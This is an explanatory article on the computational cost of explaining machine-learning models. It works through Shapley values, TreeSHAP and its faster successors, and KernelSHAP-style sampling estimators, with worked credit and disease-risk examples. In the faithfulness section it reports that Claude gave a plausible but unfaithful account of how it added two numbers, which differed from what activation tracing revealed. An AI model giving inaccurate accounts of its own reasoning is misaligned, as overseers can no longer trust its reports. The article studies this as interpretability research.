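# Cheaper and faster methods for explaining AI systems, and who uses them

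## What it costs to explain an AI system

Most AI systems in use today are models fitted to data. A bank's credit model takes the entries on a loan form and returns a score, and a language model takes text and returns more text. A model computes its output using parameters, which are numbers learned from data rather than set by hand. There can be billions of them. The field of explainable AI, or interpretability, tries to explain why a model gave a particular output in terms of its inputs, its training data or its internal parts.

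Some models need no separate explanation. Anyone can follow a loan application through a short decision tree or a points-based scorecard by hand. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use "transparency" for models that people can read directly and "explainability" for techniques applied to a model's predictions, usually afterwards and sometimes with no access beyond sending queries. Those techniques can be slow. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, reported that SHAP, a widely used tool for scoring inputs, takes around 27 seconds to explain one 32-by-32-pixel image. At that rate, a machine explaining images one at a time gets through about 130 an hour.

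### Inputs, training data and internal parts

An explanation is often an attribution, a set of scores that divide the credit for an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attributions by what receives the credit.

Input attribution scores the input features, the separate pieces of what the model receives. These are entries such as income and existing debt on a loan form, pixels in an image, and usually tokens in a language model. Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits text into before the model processes it. A loan applicant who wants to know which entry lowered their score needs this kind of explanation.

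Data attribution scores the examples a model learned from. It can help engineers find mislabelled records, or help publishers check whether a model's answer draws on their archives.

Component attribution scores parts inside the model. Nearly all current language and image systems are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and in a language model it has one activation value for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no evident connection, which makes individual neurons harder to explain. Many researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for patterns spread over many neurons.

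Attributing an output to input features, to model components or to training data can give different pictures of that output. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose input attribution shows no reliance on sensitive features such as race, while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode a biased pattern. The three kinds of attribution largely share the same techniques: changing something and observing the output, computing a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the results. But they need vastly different amounts of computation. A researcher can test an input feature by changing it and making one model call (one run of the model on one input), whereas testing a training example the same way requires deleting it and retraining the whole model.

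### The Shapley value

The obvious way to score an input feature is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. This requires one model call per feature, plus one for the unchanged input, and the scores are unreliable when features interact.

Take a credit model with three input features: income (A), repayment history (B) and postcode (C). A subset of features that stays in place while the rest drop out is a coalition. Write v for the number of points by which the score exceeds the average when the model has only that coalition to go on, and suppose that

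v(none) = 0, v(A) = 10, v(B) = 20, v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 50, v(AC) = 10, v(BC) = 20, v(ABC) = 50.

Removing A from the full set loses 30 points, removing B loses 40, and removing C loses none. These losses add up to 70, although there are only 50 points to explain. Together, A and B add 20 points that neither adds alone, and one-at-a-time removal counts those 20 points twice, once for A and once for B.

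The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, and it settles this problem. Christoph Molnar's book chapter *Shapley Values* describes it with a picture: the features enter a room in random order, and each receives the change in the prediction at the moment it walks in. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. For feature i out of a set N of d features, the formula is

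φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes on joining S. The first is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain as the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

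Three features have six orders:

| Order of entry | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The values 20, 30 and 0 sum to the required 50, and A and B split their 20 joint points evenly. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate games.

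Molnar warns that a value of 20 for income does not mean that a model trained without income would have given a score 20 points lower, or that a higher income would raise the score.

Computing v also poses a practical difficulty, because a model built for three inputs will not run on two. The software has to simulate the missing input, commonly by filling the gap with values from other cases. In Molnar's example, a model of apartment prices, the software leaves out the floor by substituting the floor of another apartment drawn at random from the data. The choice of filler affects the result. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit when the reference point is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference point is (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their reference points, so a Shapley value means little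 unless the reader knows the reference data.

### How the cost grows

Every added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features have 8 coalitions, and twenty have 1,048,576. If each model call takes 10 milliseconds, making one call per coalition for twenty features takes about 2.9 hours to explain a single output. Averaging over 100 random fillers for each coalition takes 12 days. With thirty features, even one filler per coalition takes four months. Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features, and a one-page prompt to a language model has hundreds if each token is treated as a feature.

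Chuang and colleagues compared the speed and accuracy of explanation methods on a census dataset with 13 features, few enough to compute the exact scores. The exact calculation took 5.85 seconds per case. SHAP with 4,000 sampled orders took 0.99 seconds, and SHEAR, which samples only selected coalitions, took 0.014. CoRTX, a neural network trained beforehand to output the scores, took 0.00015 seconds, about 39,000 times faster than the exact calculation. Its error against the exact scores was 0.007, compared with about 0.002 for both sampling methods. An error of that size could reorder two features with close scores but leave a dominant one in place, so whether it matters depends on how the explanation is used.

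### Gradients

Neural networks allow a different shortcut, which uses gradients. The gradient of an output contains one slope for each input, measuring how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass, which works through the network's arithmetic from the output back to the input. According to Zhang and colleagues, gradient methods need one or a few forward and backward passes, while methods that remove features need at least one model call per feature. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one pass in each direction can replace a thousand or more calls. The same method works on activations, so one backward pass can also yield estimates for many of the network's internal parts.

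A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can be badly misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The function climbs from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, so x accounts for the entire output. But at x = 1 the curve has flattened and the slope is only 0.034, which makes x look almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the slopes at many points between a reference input and the real one, but it requires a pass through the network for each point. Gradient methods also require access to the network's parameters, which outsiders who pay for a commercial model by the query do not have.

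### Where the cost falls and how methods reduce it

The number of model calls measures how much computation each explanation takes, and this computation recurs for every output that somebody wants explained. Some methods move the computation into one-off training. That works well for a stable model with many users, but *Efficient XAI Techniques* notes that long training may rule out such a method for a service whose model keeps learning from new data.

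Delay to the user is separate from price, since a thousand calls running in parallel may take little longer than one but still produce a large bill. According to the same survey, automated driving and real-time bidding need an explanation almost at once, while medical diagnosis can wait longer.

Human labour is harder to measure and, for work on internal parts, often the largest cost. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the internal pathways behind a prompt of only tens of words. Since then, software has increasingly been used to find the relevant parts, but working out what they do still largely requires a person, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Checking the finished explanations also takes human labour, and *Pitfalls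 in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) treats manual evaluation as a bottleneck for any attempt to scale up.

There are five general ways to save, and each gives something up:

- **Use the model's structure.** TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision-tree models by working through the branches, so it does not have to run every coalition. It works for no other type of model.
- **Sample better.** KernelSHAP and its successors run a limited number of coalitions and estimate the scores from those. The estimates carry random error.
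- **Learn to predict the explanation.** An amortised explainer is a second model that developers train once, after which each explanation costs about one run of it. It can be wrong on inputs unlike its training cases.
- **Replace many runs with one gradient.** The saving is large for big networks, and the result inherits the flat-slope problem.
- **Reuse earlier work.** One team can build an index of training documents, or a catalogue of a model's internal features, and others can consult it. A new model may require a new catalogue.

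In 2023, Chuang and colleagues instead divided fast methods into amortised ones, which share one trained explainer across all cases, and non-amortised ones, which start afresh on each case. The division suited their subject, mainly input attribution and counterfactual examples (the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision), but it is a poor guide to running time. On the small images mentioned earlier, the amortised explainers took 0.4 milliseconds, while the non-amortised methods ranged more than a thousandfold, from 22.8 milliseconds for Grad-CAM, a gradient method, to 27,221 for SHAP.

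### Faithfulness

The way to explain a language model's answer with the least computing is to ask the model. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude, the company's language model, how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But when they traced its activations, they found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Claude's explanation was plausible but not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output, and saving computing is of little use if the explanation isn't faithful.

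Researchers usually test the faithfulness of an input attribution by deletion. They remove features in order of attribution score, highest first, and record the model's output after each step. A faster fall in the output indicates a better ranking. In the credit example, the ranking B, A, C takes the output from 50 to 10 to 0, where it stays after the third step. A bad ranking, C, A, B, leaves it at 50 after the first step and 20 after the second. The reverse test, insertion, starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, and a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

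The set-up of a deletion test can make its result misleading. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting neural networks that model the Earth system, applies deletion tests to a prediction for Hurricane Laura and removes an input by setting it to its average in the training data. The tests never remove the predicted quantity's value six hours earlier at the same location. The network copies that value straight to its output, so if the tests had removed it, any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful.

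A more basic problem with deletion is that a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to fix this. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", retrains the model on the reduced inputs, which separates the two effects but requires a full training run for each point on the curve. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values. For language models, *ICE* (2026) uses more than one kind of removal, including cutting tokens out and swapping in tokens from other examples, because each kind distorts the text differently.

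None of these tests has become an agreed standard. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. The error figures reported with fast Shapley methods measure how closely an estimate matches the exact Shapley values, which is different from faithfulness. An estimate can match those values closely and still describe the model poorly if the values rest on unrealistic fillers.

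### Research use and production use

A method can be fast and faithful on a benchmark even if nobody relies on it. Production use means that an organisation routinely runs the method in a live product, a decision process or a safety check. Research use covers studies and released code, with no evidence of production use.

The closest thing to a published scale is a three-tier scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Sarpong and Commey describe. The lowest tier tests explanations on the model alone, the middle tier tests them with lay people on simplified tasks, and the top tier tests them with domain experts on the real task. Most evaluations of attribution are in the lowest tier, and few are in the top one. However, the scheme ranks the quality of a test, and a method can do well in a trial with doctors but never be used routinely in a hospital.

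Good evidence of production use includes the names of the organisation and the system, along with the purpose of the explanation, and preferably comes from the organisation itself. General assurances are weaker evidence. For instance, *Efficient XAI Techniques* describes one sampling method as "widely deployed in real-world systems" without naming a system alongside the claim. Download counts show interest in software but not how people use it. A bank that tests a method on its own past loans is doing research, even if the data are real and its employees wrote the paper. The method is in production use once the bank runs it routinely on live loan applications.

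## TreeSHAP: exact explanations for decision-tree models

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test checks whether one input feature is above or below a threshold, such as an income of $30,000, and the result determines which branch the case follows. The last branch ends in a leaf, which holds the tree's output, a number. Most tree models combine many trees, because a group usually predicts better than a single tree. In a bagged model such as a random forest, each tree learns from a different random sample of the training data, and the model averages their outputs. In a boosted model, training adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular libraries for building boosted models.

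A model with 500 decision trees is too large to follow by hand. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values without listing every coalition of features. The model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and each tree's output is a sum over its leaves in which every leaf except the one reached counts as zero. Shapley values add up in the same way, so TreeSHAP can score each leaf separately and total the results. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, so a tree six levels deep has at most six features to consider for each leaf, even if the model has hundreds.

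### One tree, step by step

Lundberg and colleagues use a small decision tree that scores disease risk by testing for a cough, then for a fever. Patients with neither symptom, or with only a fever, score 0. Those with only a cough score 10, and those with both score 90. A quarter of the training patients fall in each leaf, so the average score is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP divides the 65-point difference from the average between cough and fever.

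When a coalition leaves out a feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches of the test and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. It then works down the tree as follows:

1. Start at the top with an empty path and a weight of 1.
2. Take the "cough" branch. The whole case goes this way if the coalition includes cough, and half of it does if cough is missing, so TreeSHAP records the fractions 1 and 0.5. It also keeps a running weight for each coalition size. These are now 0.25 for the empty coalition and 0.5 for cough alone. Each is the recorded fraction times ½, the chance that cough comes after, or before, one other feature in a random order.
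3. Take the "fever" branch, which has the same two fractions. The weights become 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3 for coalitions of zero, one and two features.
4. At the 90-point leaf, score fever by undoing its entry. The weights return to 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 0.75. Multiply by the difference that fever makes (1 − 0.5) and by 90 to get 33.75. Cough gets the same.
5. Go back up and take the "no fever" branch to the 10-point leaf. Fever's fractions here are 0 if known and 0.5 if missing. Cough gets 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25, and fever gets 0.75 × (0 − 0.5) × 10 = −3.75, because knowing about the fever rules this leaf out.
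6. Skip the arithmetic for the other two leaves, since they hold 0.

Cough gets 35 points and fever gets 30, which sum to 65. If a path tests the same feature twice, TreeSHAP undoes the earlier entry and merges it with the new one.

An older shortcut, the Saabas method, credits each test with the change in the average score as the patient moves down the tree. The average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough should rank higher, because it raises the risk on its own as well as in combination with fever. The method gets the ranking wrong because it considers the features only in the order the tree tests them.

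### The cost

At each leaf, TreeSHAP undoes up to D features, where D is the depth of the tree, updating up to D weights each time. For T trees with L leaves each, the number of steps is of order T·L·D². A model with 500 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 6 needs 500 × 64 × 36, or about 1.15 million basic steps. If the model has 30 features, there are about 1.07 billion coalitions, and running each one through all 32,000 leaves would take about 34 trillion steps. Extra features add almost no computation to TreeSHAP unless they make the trees larger.

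Using TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. That is fast enough for one loan applicant, but a million cases would take about 22 hours at that rate. *Fast TreeSHAP* says that TreeSHAP sometimes takes up most of the computing time in industrial jobs with millions of entries, and it presents two faster variants.

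### Faster versions

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, removed one factor of D by giving each leaf a polynomial, with one factor per feature on its path. For the 90-point leaf it is

22.5 (2 + y)(2 + y).

The 22.5 is the leaf's contribution when both features are missing (90 × 0.5 × 0.5), and each 2 means that the contribution doubles when one of the features becomes known. To score fever, the algorithm divides out one factor, leaving 45 + 22.5y. It then averages the coefficients, 45 and 22.5, and multiplies by 2 − 1, which again gives 33.75. On longer paths, the average is weighted according to coalition size.

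Linear TreeSHAP takes fewer steps because it adds the polynomials of neighbouring leaves together on the way back up the tree, so it divides once per branch instead of once per feature at every leaf. This reduces the number of steps to order T·L·D, or 192,000 in the example above. On a single processor core, Linear TreeSHAP was faster than both TreeSHAP and Fast TreeSHAP at every depth tested from 2 to 18, on census and superconductor data. However, it is prone to rounding errors, as its lead author, Peng Yu, and two co-authors later acknowledged.

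*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) runs TreeSHAP's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). It splits the trees into separate paths from top to leaf and merges repeated tests of the same feature. It then packs the paths into groups of 32 threads that run in step. Each thread handles one feature on a path and passes its weights to its neighbour. Small models gained little or nothing, and for one medium-sized model, ordinary processors were faster on batches of fewer than about 180 cases. With eight GPUs, it explained 1.2 million cases per second for the same model, a rate the team estimated would take 6,850 ordinary processor cores.

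The sparse Fourier method of Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, does part of the work in advance. It rewrites the model as a sum of terms that can each be reused for every explanation. Let c be −1 for a patient with a cough and +1 for one without, and let f do the same for fever. The tree above becomes

25 − 25c − 20f + 20cf.

A patient with both symptoms scores 25 + 25 + 20 + 20 = 90. A short formula gives the Shapley values of each term. Here cough gets 25 from its own term plus half of the 20 from the joint term, for a total of 35, and fever gets 20 + 10 = 30. The method needs yes-or-no features, so numbers such as income have to be sorted into bands first. The number of terms can also grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth, which is 64 for a depth of 3 and 65,536 for a depth of 8. An earlier version, *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse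 Fourier Function Approximation* (2024), reported that the advantage shrank on two of its four datasets as the trees got deeper.

The most important recent successor to TreeSHAP is *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026). To calculate one feature's contribution, it treats every other feature as present with probability p. At the 90-point leaf, fever then adds 45 × (0.5 + 0.5p) points, and averaging over all p from 0 to 1 again gives 33.75. Longer paths give longer polynomials, but in the team's tests eight fixed values of p were enough to reach the limit of standard computer precision, even in very deep trees. In practice, this removes the remaining factor of D. The method also avoids the serious rounding errors that TreeSHAP, though exact in theory, accumulated beyond depth 32 in the hardest test. The team credits *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) with an equivalent calculation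 for single features, which they extended to interactions.

| Method | Reported by | Test | Hardware | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUTreeShap | Mitchell and colleagues | Medium and large XGBoost models on four datasets, 10,000 cases | One V100 GPU against 40 Xeon cores | 13–19× over TreeSHAP |
| Sparse Fourier | Gorji and colleagues | Random forests on protein and GPU-tuning data, depths 3 to 8 | One GPU | About 10× or more over TreeSHAP on two of four datasets |
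| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Wettenstein and colleagues | 12 XGBoost models on the same four datasets as GPUTreeShap, 1,000 cases | Xeon processor | 1.06–10.59× over TreeSHAP, median 3.84× |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Wettenstein and colleagues | As above | One V100 GPU | 1.84–6.95× over GPUTreeShap |
| QuadraSHAP | *QuadraSHAP* (2026) | Models with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves and depths up to 100 | Ordinary processor | 2–4× over Linear TreeSHAP, 15–30× over the SHAP library |

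The speedups cannot be multiplied together because the baselines and models differ. Most of the gain is on large models. For the smallest model of California house prices, 1,000 explanations took about 0.003 seconds with either TreeSHAP or Quadrature-TreeSHAP. For the largest model of clothing images, they took 51.8 seconds with TreeSHAP and 5.6 seconds with Quadrature-TreeSHAP.

### Path-dependent and interventional values

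These methods are exact only for a given way of filling in missing features, and two ways are in common use. Path-dependent values use the shares of training cases recorded in the tree, as in the worked example. Interventional values, also called background SHAP, fill in missing features from other cases, as in Molnar's apartment example, and average the results over a chosen background dataset.

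In the example, cough and fever were independent, and both approaches give 35 and 30. Suppose instead that the symptoms usually occur together. Of 100 training patients, 45 have both, 45 have neither, 5 have only a cough and 5 have only a fever. The average score is now 41, which leaves 49 points to divide for a patient with both:

| Type of value | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests cough first | 43 | 6 |
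| Path-dependent, tree tests fever first | 9 | 40 |
| Interventional, either tree | 27 | 22 |

When fever is missing, the path-dependent calculation averages over only the patients who reached the cough branch. Nine in ten of them have a fever, so cough alone raises the expected score to 82, leaving little for fever to add. The interventional calculation uses the fever statuses of all 100 patients, half of whom have a fever, and gives an expected score of 50.

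The two trees give every patient the same score, but changing the order of the tests nearly reverses the path-dependent values. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* acknowledges this inconsistency but says path-dependent values are the most widely used variant because they are fast to compute. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) cites a related criticism, that the theory behind TreeSHAP's estimates is poorly understood.

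Interventional values have a different weakness, which is that they depend partly on the model's behaviour in rare cases. The calculation treats half of the coughing patients as having no fever, when only one in ten of them lacks one. A third option is to average over real patients who share the known features, which gives 25 and 24 here. Sarpong and Commey call these conditional values and note that they match interventional values only when the features are independent. Conditional values are hard to estimate for a model with many features, because few training cases will match on all the known ones.

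For explaining a loan refusal, interventional values are usually the better choice. They do not depend on how the trees are arranged, and the lender can choose the comparison group, such as recently approved applicants. But they have been slow to compute, because the SHAP library compares every case with every background row. Explaining 1,000 cases against 1,000 background rows takes a million comparisons.

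*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduces WOODELF, which avoids this by reducing each row to a pattern of yes-or-no answers along the path to each leaf. It then counts the background rows with each pattern and works with those counts. Explaining 3 million cases against 5 million background rows took 162 seconds on ordinary processors and 16 seconds on a GPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. WOODELF works less well on deep trees because they have too many possible patterns. Its computation grows as 3 to the power of the tree's depth, which *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces to roughly 2 to that power. For trees of depth 12 on a fraud dataset, that cut the time from 58 minutes to under 2 minutes.

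### The case for a simpler model

Even correct Shapley values leave out a lot. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives the example of a mortality score of 4 that TreeSHAP splits into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. The survey argues that this explanation is itself a black box unless the user knows what the numbers mean and why they should be added. In the fever example, the values 35 and 30 don't show that most of the risk requires both symptoms. Interaction values help by splitting the 65 points into 25 for cough alone, 20 for fever alone and 20 for the combination. These values used to take a very long time to compute, but GPUTreeShap cut one such job from six hours to a minute.

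Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks many organisations should not be using black boxes. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models. She and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, noise in the data allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones. She also points out that many models often fit the same data equally well, and that a feature that is important in one may be unimportant in another. A TreeSHAP explanation covers only the model the organisation happened to choose.

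An explainable boosting machine is one alternative, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. It is trained with boosted trees, but each tree uses only one feature or one pair. A lender can plot every curve, and an applicant's explanation is the list of points that the curves assign, with no further computation or approximation. If the model has no pair terms, each feature's interventional Shapley value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average, so running TreeSHAP would add nothing. This type of model cannot represent a pattern that depends on three features at once, and one with hundreds of curves and pairs is still a lot to read.

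People who keep tree ensembles reply that they can have both accuracy and explanations. Mitchell and colleagues say TreeSHAP lets models with state-of-the-art performance produce interpretable predictions. The *WOODELF-HD* paper cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13. Trees that deep can combine many more than two features, although they may also test the same few repeatedly. An organisation with a working ensemble can also add TreeSHAP without replacing and revalidating the model.

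A lender can compare the accuracy of the two kinds of model by testing them on the same data. If an explainable boosting machine matches the ensemble, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut, because the lender gets a complete account of the model without losing accuracy. If the ensemble is clearly more accurate, the lender has to decide whether the improvement justifies relying on a partial explanation.

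### Software and use

Lundberg and colleagues released TreeSHAP in the SHAP library, a free Python package, and it was already part of XGBoost and LightGBM by 2018. XGBoost users get path-dependent values by adding one setting to a prediction request. For a yes-or-no decision, those values are normally in log-odds, the scale on which the trees' outputs are added, so a lender cannot read them as percentage points of default risk. The CPU version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP has been merged into XGBoost's code for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP library passes path-dependent jobs for XGBoost models to XGBoost itself, so its users get the faster method without changing their own code.

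Evidence of production use is weaker. Gorji and colleagues, drawing on *Fast TreeSHAP*, mention industrial jobs that explain hundreds of millions of cases for feed ranking, advertising and subscription prediction. They say some of these jobs take tens of hours. That suggests routine use at large companies, but they name no company or system. The evidence from lending and fraud detection is mostly research. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* cites published studies of credit risk, loan default and card fraud, and the fraud data used to test WOODELF came from a public competition.

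Researchers also use TreeSHAP to explain models that are not made of trees. They train a tree ensemble, called a proxy model, to imitate the original model and then apply TreeSHAP to the proxy. The Shapley values are exact for the proxy, but they are only as faithful to the original model as the proxy is.

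## KernelSHAP and its successors: better sampling for any model

TreeSHAP needs access to a model's trees, so it can't explain a neural network or a commercial service that returns only outputs. Other methods work for any model because they only need to choose a coalition, fill in the missing features and call the model. There may be millions or billions of coalitions, so these methods have to estimate Shapley values from a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

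The simplest method is permutation sampling, which averages each feature's changes over a random sample of orders instead of all orders. With d features, one order takes d + 1 coalitions and gives one estimate for every feature. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many calls. The method also uses its calls inefficiently, because each coalition's value helps to score at most two features, the one that just joined and the one that joins next.

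### KernelSHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017. It makes every call count towards every feature's score by turning the problem into a regression. Imagine replacing the model with a simple sum, in which each feature is worth a fixed number of points and a coalition is worth the total of its members. No such sum will match every coalition if features interact. But Charnes and colleagues had shown in 1988 that, with the right weights, the best-fitting points are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP looks for the scores φ that minimise

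Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ ]²,

where the outer sum runs over every coalition S except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum over the features in S. The scores must add up to v(all) − v(none). The weight is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.

In the credit example, all six coalitions have a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values of 20, 30 and 0 predict 20 points for income alone, which is worth 10. Their predictions are also 10 points too high for three other coalitions. Even so, no other scores that sum to 50 fit the six coalitions better.

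With more features, the weights become very uneven. Among 20 features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten has a weight of about 0.000001, 49,000 times smaller. Most of this gap comes from the definition of the Shapley value, which averages over random orders of adding the features. A given feature comes first in one order out of 20, but a given set of ten fills the first ten places in only one out of 184,756. Small and large coalitions are also the easiest to interpret. A coalition of one shows what a feature does alone, and a coalition missing one feature shows what the model loses without it.

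Running every coalition would take as much computation as the exact calculation, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and solves the regression using only that sample.

The plain 2017 method is now used mostly as a baseline. The SHAP library's version pairs coalitions, as described below, and runs every coalition of a given size when the budget allows. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared the two on eight datasets, using ten coalitions per feature. On census data, the average squared error, relative to the squared size of the scores, was 0.060 for the plain method and 0.010 for the library's. This corresponds to estimates that are off by about 25% and 10%.

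### Pairing each coalition with its complement

With pairing, whenever the software draws a coalition, it also runs the complement, which contains all the other features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) gives an example with six features, in which software that draws features 1 and 2 also runs features 3, 4, 5 and 6. The regression stays the same. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

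*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works. The paper splits a coalition's value into an odd part, which is half the difference between its value and its complement's, and an even part, which is half their sum. In the credit example, income alone is worth 10 points and the other two features together are worth 20, so for income alone the odd part is −5 and the even part is 15. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If every coalition had the same value as its complement, a feature that added 5 points in one order of entry would subtract 5 in the reverse order, and its average contribution would be zero. The even part is therefore noise, and subtracting the value of one member of a pair from the other's removes it.

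In the credit example, two pairs are enough. Income alone gives 10 and the other two features together give 20, so φ(A) − φ(B) − φ(C) should equal −10. Since the three scores sum to 50, φ(A) must be 20. The same step for repayment history gives 30, which leaves 0 for postcode. These scores are exact because no interaction involves more than two features. More generally, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that paired KernelSHAP gives the same scores as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, without fitting those terms.

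Pairing halves the number of independent draws, so 1,000 calls provide only 500. *Adalina* (2026), which presents a different sampling method, shows that pairing can make its estimates worse. Pairing helps only if the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average, which means the even part must be larger than the odd part. In the tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, however, pairing was better on every dataset.

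### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP is equally likely to draw coalitions of any size, whereas KernelSHAP favors very small and very large ones. With 20 features, about 30% of KernelSHAP's draws are coalitions of 1 or 19 features, and less than 3% are coalitions of 10. A data point's leverage measures how much a regression depends on that point because no others provide the same information. Musco and Witter proved that a coalition's leverage is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so every size has the same total leverage. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size at random from 1 to d − 1, where d is the number of features, and then draws a random coalition of that size along with its complement. It reweights the regression to account for the new probabilities, so it still estimates Shapley values.

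This choice comes with a guarantee. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a number of calls on the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

is enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the fitted sum's squared error is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. The squared error of the scores themselves is then at most εγ times their squared size. Here γ measures how badly even the best sum misses the true coalition values. If the number of features doubles, the number of calls needed only slightly more than doubles, whereas the number of coalitions is squared. Once the first term is covered, doubling the calls halves the bound on the squared error.

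The guarantee is weak when features interact strongly, because that makes γ large. It also leaves out constant factors, so a bank can't use it to work out how many model calls it needs. Chen and colleagues later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too, so the practical reason to choose Leverage SHAP is its accuracy. With ten coalitions per feature, its error was on average about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. On data about crime in US communities, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.023 for KernelSHAP.

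### Correcting a fitted model

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP are least accurate when a simple sum is a poor description of the model. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use a more flexible stand-in:

1. Draw coalitions and run the model on each.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the model's output from which features were present.
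3. Compute the exact Shapley values of those trees.
4. Measure how far the trees miss on coalitions held back from the fitting, use the misses to estimate a correction for each feature, and add it.

Explaining a proxy model with TreeSHAP alone stops at step 3, so the scores reflect the proxy's mistakes. Step 4 removes that bias because Shapley values are additive, so the scores for the trees plus the scores for the misses equal the scores for the original model. The random error then depends on the size of the misses instead of the size of the outputs. To avoid wasting calls, the method repeats the process ten times, holding back a different tenth of the coalitions each time.

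With 40 coalitions per feature, the average squared error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP. The advantage over Leverage SHAP grew with more model calls because the trees fitted better. With very few calls, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

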